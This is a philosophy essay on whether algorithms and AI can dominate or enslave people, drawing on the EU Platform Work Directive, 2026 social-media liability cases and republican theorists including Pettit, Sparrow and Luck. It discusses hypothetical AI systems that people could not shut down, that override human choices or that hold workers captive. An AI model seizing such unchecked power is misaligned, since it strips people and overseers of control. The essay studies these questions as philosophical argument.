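The European Union adopted its Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) in 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive presumes that people who work through a platform are its employees if the facts show "direction and control", unless the platform proves otherwise. Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that these facts include automated monitoring and decision-making, and that they matter more than the terms of the contract. In effect, the law treats the directions a courier gets from an app as coming from the company.

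The directive also bans firing by algorithm and requires platforms to explain how their automated systems monitor and evaluate workers, according to Human Rights Watch. Platforms may not track off-duty workers, monitor their private conversations or predict whether they will join a union. They must consult workers' representatives before introducing these systems or changing them substantially. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, workers can also ask for a human to review significant decisions and can contest decisions about their working conditions.

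Lazar's third condition is that someone has effective control over the system. The directive requires the platform to make sure that someone does. How well this works will depend on whether reviewers have enough time, access to the records and the authority to say no. A reviewer who has to approve 500 dismissals a day and never hears from the couriers will do little more than sign them.

Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Europinione reported that Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute told EUobserver the Czech Republic might even use the new law to weaken protections for other workers. The directive also covers only platform work, so it doesn't help warehouse pickers who are employed directly.

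In 2026, American courts considered responsibility for a different kind of system, social media. A young woman called Kaley sued several social media companies for getting her addicted as a child and damaging her mental health. Her lawyers focused on how the companies had designed their services rather than on what other people had posted, according to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). In March, a Los Angeles jury awarded her $6 million. Duffy's *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that the jury found Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms negligently, knew the design was dangerous, failed to warn people and caused her substantial harm. It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube.

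Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, so the jury did not have to decide whether a feed has power of its own. A company may be liable precisely because it lets its product run out of control. The verdict also did not establish that the feeds controlled Kaley, since a design can harm someone without making them act in a particular way. Meta objected that no one can link teenagers' mental health to a single app. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

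Several later cases were settled before a jury could decide them. In August Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram to settle claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). In October it settled with the second of two teenagers whose claims were due for trial in Los Angeles, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). Snap, the remaining defendant, then settled too. The next test trials should begin in March 2027, according to Cybernews' *Snap settles teen harm lawsuit over Snapchat’s addictive features*.

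New Mexico had sued Meta separately and won. In March a jury there found thousands of violations, which led to a $375 million penalty. In August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and change its platforms, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). The changes included mandatory warnings, restrictions on AI chatbots and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. Meta would still largely decide what the feed is optimized for during those hours, which average about three a day.

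## Can something that is not a person dominate or enslave people?

The lawsuits over social media could blame companies. A company is a legal person and an organised group that makes decisions, so a court can order it to pay or to change what it does. Markets, customs and computer programs are harder to blame. The republican theorists Philip Pettit and Frank Lovett think there is a principled reason for this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that "to be dominated is to have a master", and that only an agent can be a master.

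### Why a master has to be an agent

Republican political theorists treat domination as a complaint against other people. A drought can ruin a farmer as completely as a landlord can, but on this view it does not dominate him, because drought and disease would threaten him however well everyone treated him.

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) defines an agent as a system that can reliably achieve a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of those circumstances. Some agents work out a new plan for each situation, as a local council does when it looks for ways to make a town safer. Others match situations to ready-made plans, as a team of lifeguards does when it has one plan for a swimmer caught in a rip current and another for a swimmer with cramp. Pettit used to deny that such a team had a will, but here he drops that view and allows that the team could dominate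 swimmers if it had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim.

This definition does not mention experience. A virus does not meet it because it does not represent anything. The imagined AI agent that spent a weekend chasing unpaid rent seems to meet it, since the agent kept records of which letters worked and changed its methods to bring in more money.

Pettit also requires a dominator to be aware of its power, because people can't use a means of interfering if they don't know they have it. *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (Gädeke, 2020) gives the example of a man who walks through a park with a gun in his bag and doesn't know it is there. The rent agent had the information that it could add fees and call in debt collectors, and it used that information. If awareness matters only for the reason Pettit gives, stored information should be enough, even without consciousness. However, Pettit was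 writing about people and organisations, and might require more of a machine.

Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, draw the opposite conclusion from Pettit's theory. They argue that governments could make people freer by automating decisions that now depend on an official's discretion, because automated systems have no will and so cannot dominate anyone. A police officer who may search people on "reasonable suspicion" leaves them at the mercy of his judgement, whereas a traffic camera has no discretion over drivers. This is persuasive about cameras, which have no goal that they would try to reach another way if the first way failed. They made an exception for highly advanced AI with something equivalent to a will, but considered it remote from their concerns. It is less remote now that AI agents can plan and carry out long tasks.

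The problem of "cheap domination" gives republicans a second reason to insist that only agents can dominate. The philosopher Niko Kolodny argues that Pettit's theory makes domination inescapable, because strangers could always band together against someone. Pettit replies that having power over someone differs from possibly gaining it later. Suppose a woman's neighbour has a key to her flat. He can walk in tonight, so he has power over her now. A burglar might also copy the key next year, but that is only a risk that somebody will gain such power. By the same reasoning, a superintelligent machine that nobody has built does not dominate anyone, however worrying the prospect.

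### Markets, laws and customs

Some nineteenth-century labour reformers saw domination in social structures. One of them wrote in 1886 that the worker "cannot produce without giving himself a boss, or master". Before any boss has hired this worker, it is hard to name the agent who has made him less free.

William Clare Roberts finds a similar idea in Marx. On Roberts's reading, people who sell things for a living have to think about profit before deciding what to do, just as a slave has to think about what the master wants. A baker who believes wholemeal bread is better for people will still have to make white bread or close if only white bread is profitable. People also have trouble challenging the market, because they can compete only by selling something better or cheaper, which keeps the market going. In an interview with Polychroniou, Roberts said this impersonal domination transforms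 the other kinds of domination people experience. For instance, a foreman who bullies his staff may be trying to keep up with a rival firm.

Gädeke instead thinks domination always depends on norms and practices that systematically empower some people and disempower others. A slave could be stronger and cleverer than his master, she points out, but the master had a legal power of ownership that the state would enforce. A mugger with a gun has only an opportunity to coerce his victim, so he does not necessarily dominate him. But in a society that treats a woman's "no" as part of flirting, men have power over women even if many never use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that, on Gädeke's view, a woman who avoided every relationship in which a man could dominate her would still live under those norms.

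Hasan goes further in *Republicanism and Structural Domination*, arguing that the institution of slavery dominates the slave and labour law dominates the worker. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that he thinks individuals as such never dominate. But a woman whose owner sells her son has a complaint against that owner as well as against slavery, because another owner under the same laws might have kept the family together.

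Republicans usually reply, as they do about algo-bosses, that agents dominate people through structures. *Up Close and Personal*, a conference paper about domination at work, develops this reply against Alex Gourevitch, who argues that slaves and workers have "many masters". Roman citizens caught runaway slaves and defended the laws that upheld slavery, so Gourevitch counts all of them among each slave's masters. The paper accepts that these citizens helped to cause the slave's condition. But if that made them masters, a worker who supported the property laws that force people to look for paid work would dominate himself. It is clearer to say that the citizens helped to put the slave in one man's power.

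### A worker who must have some employer

Suppose a woman can leave any of 50 warehouses for another without losing anything, but she has no savings, land or tools, so she has to work in one of them. No single employer can threaten her with much, since she could start at another warehouse the next day. Pettit has suggested that a well-functioning labour market could protect workers in this way, but Gourevitch objects that they would still have to work for somebody.

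The warehouses may treat people differently. One manager might shout, while another gives the worst jobs to anyone who complains. If so, the view that only agents dominate can explain what is wrong. The worker will spend each day under some manager's discretion, and the distribution of property is objectionable because it puts her there. Being able to leave easily limits what each manager can get away with, but it gives her no say in how a warehouse runs.

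Competition could also force all 50 warehouses to offer the same pay and demand the same pace. Suppose each spends 100 to ship a load, including 50 on wages, and charges 103. A manager who raised wages by 10% would spend 105 and lose 2 on every load. *Up Close and Personal* says that if a kidnapper forces someone at gunpoint to act as a jailer, the jailer does not dominate the prisoner, because the jailer has no real choice. The managers seem to have similarly little choice over wages, although no kidnapper is forcing them. Supporters of the agent requirement therefore have to say that nobody dominates the woman in this respect, even though she can't get better pay anywhere.

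She seems to have a serious complaint, and Pettit doesn't deny it. He accepts that an injustice can have no offender, as when a new technology makes people's hard-earned skills worthless. The complaint then goes to the state, because the state can put things right. If a law raised wages in every warehouse, they could all raise their prices together, so a kind employer would not go out of business by paying more. Someone who thought the market dominated her could support the same law.

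The market does not control her wages the way a thermostat controls a room's temperature, because it has no target for them. A warehouse that pays more loses customers, which looks like correction, but each customer is only looking for a cheap delivery. If customers began to prefer warehouses with well-paid staff and were willing to pay more, the same competition would push wages up.

The structural view better explains why changing employers doesn't help her. The agent view explains why it is pointless to plead with a market but may be worth pleading with a manager. If structures can dominate, a computer system with no goals could be part of what dominates people, just as a law could. If only agents can dominate, it matters much more whether the system is an agent.

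### Would a friendly superintelligence be a master?

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if computers got control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Many people who worry about such machines hope to make them friendly. Sparrow argues that even a friendly one would be our master, because pets with kind owners are still pets. The argument runs roughly as follows:

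1. People should want to be free.
2. They are not free if anything dominates them.
3. Something dominates them if it can interfere in their choices at will, even if it never does.
4. A superintelligent machine, however friendly, could interfere in their choices at will.
5. So people should not want even a friendly superintelligent machine to exist.

Sparrow defends step 4 even for a machine that asked people what they wanted and did only that. Sparrow argues that a government has to fear what will happen if it stops listening to its citizens, because they can ultimately overthrow it. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that people could not overthrow a machine so much cleverer than they are. People therefore could not make it keep listening. Sparrow expects that they would try to please it, as dogs and cats try to please whoever feeds them.

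The argument depends on the assumption that nobody could stop the machine. If several independent groups could each shut it down, and it could not prevent them, it could not interfere with people at will. Sparrow argues only about what would follow if someone built a superintelligence, and doesn't claim to know whether anyone will.

Gädeke's theory might imply that a machine ruling by force alone, without the support of any law or custom, would not dominate people, because it would resemble the mugger. But the machine would differ from the mugger if it held power permanently and no court could punish it. A mugging is usually brief, and the law can punish the mugger afterwards. Even if we refused to call the machine's rule domination, people would have just as much reason to fear it.

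Kolodny offers a different way to resist Sparrow's comparison. He thinks the main evil in slavery is subordination, or ranking below another person, and that only individual humans can subordinate one another. According to Pettit, Kolodny considers it a kind of category mistake to rank a person below a collective body such as a state. On his view, ranking people below a machine would presumably be a mistake too. Pettit answers that slaves complain mainly of being in someone's power, and that their low rank follows from this. His answer seems right about the woman whose master was a philosophical zombie, since she couldn't leave even though she had no conscious superior.

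In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) challenges step 1. Luck tests the rest of the argument by replacing the machine with God, whom Luck takes to be at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as the machine. God could interfere in people's choices whenever he liked, and they could not overthrow him. So anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should also hope that God does not exist. Luck suggests that people who hope God exists should deny that we ought to want complete freedom.

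To support this, Luck imagines two futures in which humanity becomes decadent and decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxuries. In the first, a friendly machine cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the machine can act against human interests when doing so is right, and it stops the attack. The second future is plainly better, even though the machine dominates people. Luck concludes that we should want to be free, but not so free that nothing could dominate us for the right reasons.

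The example shows that somebody should be able to stop an atrocity, but it is less clear that this requires unchecked power. Police officers stop people from committing murder, and courts can overrule the police. Luck could answer that humanity as a whole is the wrongdoer in this story, so a check controlled by humans would fail. A council that included the aliens might be a better check, but the story has no such council.

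Luck also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some power to dominate their children, because removing it would deprive children of care and intimacy that matter more. Luck admits that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are. Children also grow up, while a superintelligent machine might never treat humanity as ready to govern itself.

Sparrow's machine would still be a master even if Luck is right. Luck argues only that having such a master might be worthwhile, and isn't confident that a friendly machine would be the right kind of master.

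### A machine that could not want to harm people

Sparrow admits that one case pushes republican ideas about freedom to their limits. Engineers might build a machine that was certain never to want to harm people. Sparrow thinks it would still dominate them, since it could harm them if it wanted to. People would be free only if the machine *could not* act against their interests, presumably because its design made it unable to want to. But Sparrow suspects that a machine with such limits might not be an agent at all. It would then fail to be a master both because it had no power to harm people at will and because it was not an agent that could hold such power.

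Luck doubts that limits on what a machine can want would stop it from being an agent. Most people could not make themselves want to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents. This reply is convincing if the machine is incapable of only a few desires, though Luck allows that a machine incapable of very many might be different.

Pettit's theory allows for an agent that is harmless in this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he thinks a psychological restraint on a powerful person reduces domination only if it disables them, as a deep-seated neurosis might. Kindness is not enough, because a kind person could still choose to be cruel. A machine that could not form the desire to hurt anyone seems more like the neurotic person than the kind one.

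A machine that cannot want to harm people could still overrule them. For example, a machine that cannot want anyone to die might therefore close every mountain to climbers. The climbers might think the danger is worth it but have no way to change the machine's decision or get around it. Luck quotes Pettit's view that it is a clear case of domination to impose your own interpretation of other people's interests on them. Sparrow worries about this too, since engineers who fixed a machine's motives would also fix its idea of what is good for people.

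The engineers could instead make the machine unable to override people's decisions. It could warn the climbers about avalanches, but they would be free to climb. Even if it were far more intelligent than they were, it would advise them on this matter without being their master.

### Does arbitrary power need a will?

In earlier work quoted by Sparrow, Pettit explained arbitrary interference through the Latin word *arbitrium*, meaning the decision or judgement of an agent. In his 2026 paper, "arbitrary" means roughly "unchecked". The older wording suggests that something must decide how a power is used, but the newer wording could apply even if nothing does.

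For Pettit, a dominator must be an agent, not only a source of unchecked power. Otherwise, storms would count as having arbitrary power over sailors. This condition is difficult to apply to systems that respond to individual people but do not clearly have a will.

Suppose a welfare office uses a program that cuts a claimant's payment by £10 for every missed appointment. The office publishes the rule, and nobody can appeal. Claimants may think the rule is harsh, but they know what missing an appointment will lead to and can plan for it. Lovett argues that public rules, reliably enforced, reduce domination even when a powerful group wrote them for its own benefit. Pettit would add that the claimants are still subject to whoever can change the rule, unless they have some control over that person. On either view, the program itself has no arbitrary power.

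Now suppose the office replaces the rule with a system that has learned to score how cooperative each claimant is. It adjusts their payments based on the scores, which nobody can explain. Claimants start to answer its messages at once, avoid complaining and swap rumours about what raises their scores. Pettit's test for freedom is whether people can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. The system has no moods and may have no experience, but these claimants have good reason for both, because their payments depend on how it scores them and they can't control that.

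Arbitrary power therefore seems to require something whose assessment decides what happens to people and which they cannot check, but not a will that anybody feels. One could object that the welfare office holds the power because it can replace the system. That is probably true while the office understands what the system is doing, but Sparks and Jayaram accept that a designer may sometimes be right to say the consequences were unforeseeable.

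A system's lack of feeling may even remove a check on its power. Pettit observes that the powerful often hold back because they want other people's esteem or fear being shunned. A landlord who wants his neighbours' respect may hesitate to evict a family in winter. Sparks and Jayaram likewise point out that citizens can influence officials by blaming and resenting them, but can't sensibly resent an automated process. Designers could build a system that relented when people complained. But they would then choose which complaints counted, and the people affected would need some control over that choice.

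### Could a machine hold people as property?

The law no longer allows anyone to own people, so everyone who holds slaves today does so without a valid title. This weakens the objection that a machine cannot enslave people because it is not a legal person and so cannot own anything. When the law did allow people to be owned, some of the owners were not human beings. Some temples owned slaves, and so did the Dutch West India Company, though people had to exercise the master's powers on their behalf.

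Courts now ask whether someone is in fact subject to the powers of ownership. Imagine a computer system that runs a remote brickworks. It directs guards to take workers' passports on arrival, controls the gates and charges so much for food that nobody ever takes home a wage. When it has too many workers, it sells some of them to another site. It can take payment in cryptocurrency, which requires a secret key but no legal identity. If another system replaces it, the new system takes over the workers, much as an heir inherited slaves.

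These are the signs of possession that the Bellagio–Harvard guidelines describe. The 1926 treaty defines slavery by the condition of the victim and does not specify what must exercise the powers. So there is a good case that the workers would be slaves, even if no human had planned their captivity.

Convicting a slaveholder would be harder, because the law requires intent. If a machine cannot have intent in the legal sense, prosecutors would have to look for people who did, such as the guards or a director who knew about the locked gates. If each of them had understood only a small part of what was going on, there could be slaves but nobody a court could convict of enslaving them.

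The brickworks fits Patterson's definition less well. If a worker escaped and reached an honest police station, the law would recognise her as free, and her marriage and her children would still be hers. The slaves Patterson describes had no such protection. A machine could hold slaves in Patterson's sense only if a human society supported it, or if it were powerful enough to break people's family ties on its own.

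A pet's owner can sell it or have it put down, and a machine that did this to people would be treating them as property. But Sparrow supposes that his machine is friendly, so it might never sell anyone or make anyone work. In Rome, a kindly master's slaves were still slaves because he legally owned them. The machine would not legally own anyone, and if it also never used an owner's powers, a modern court would have no grounds for calling the people under it slaves. They would still have a master in Pettit's sense, and nothing would prevent it from using those powers later.
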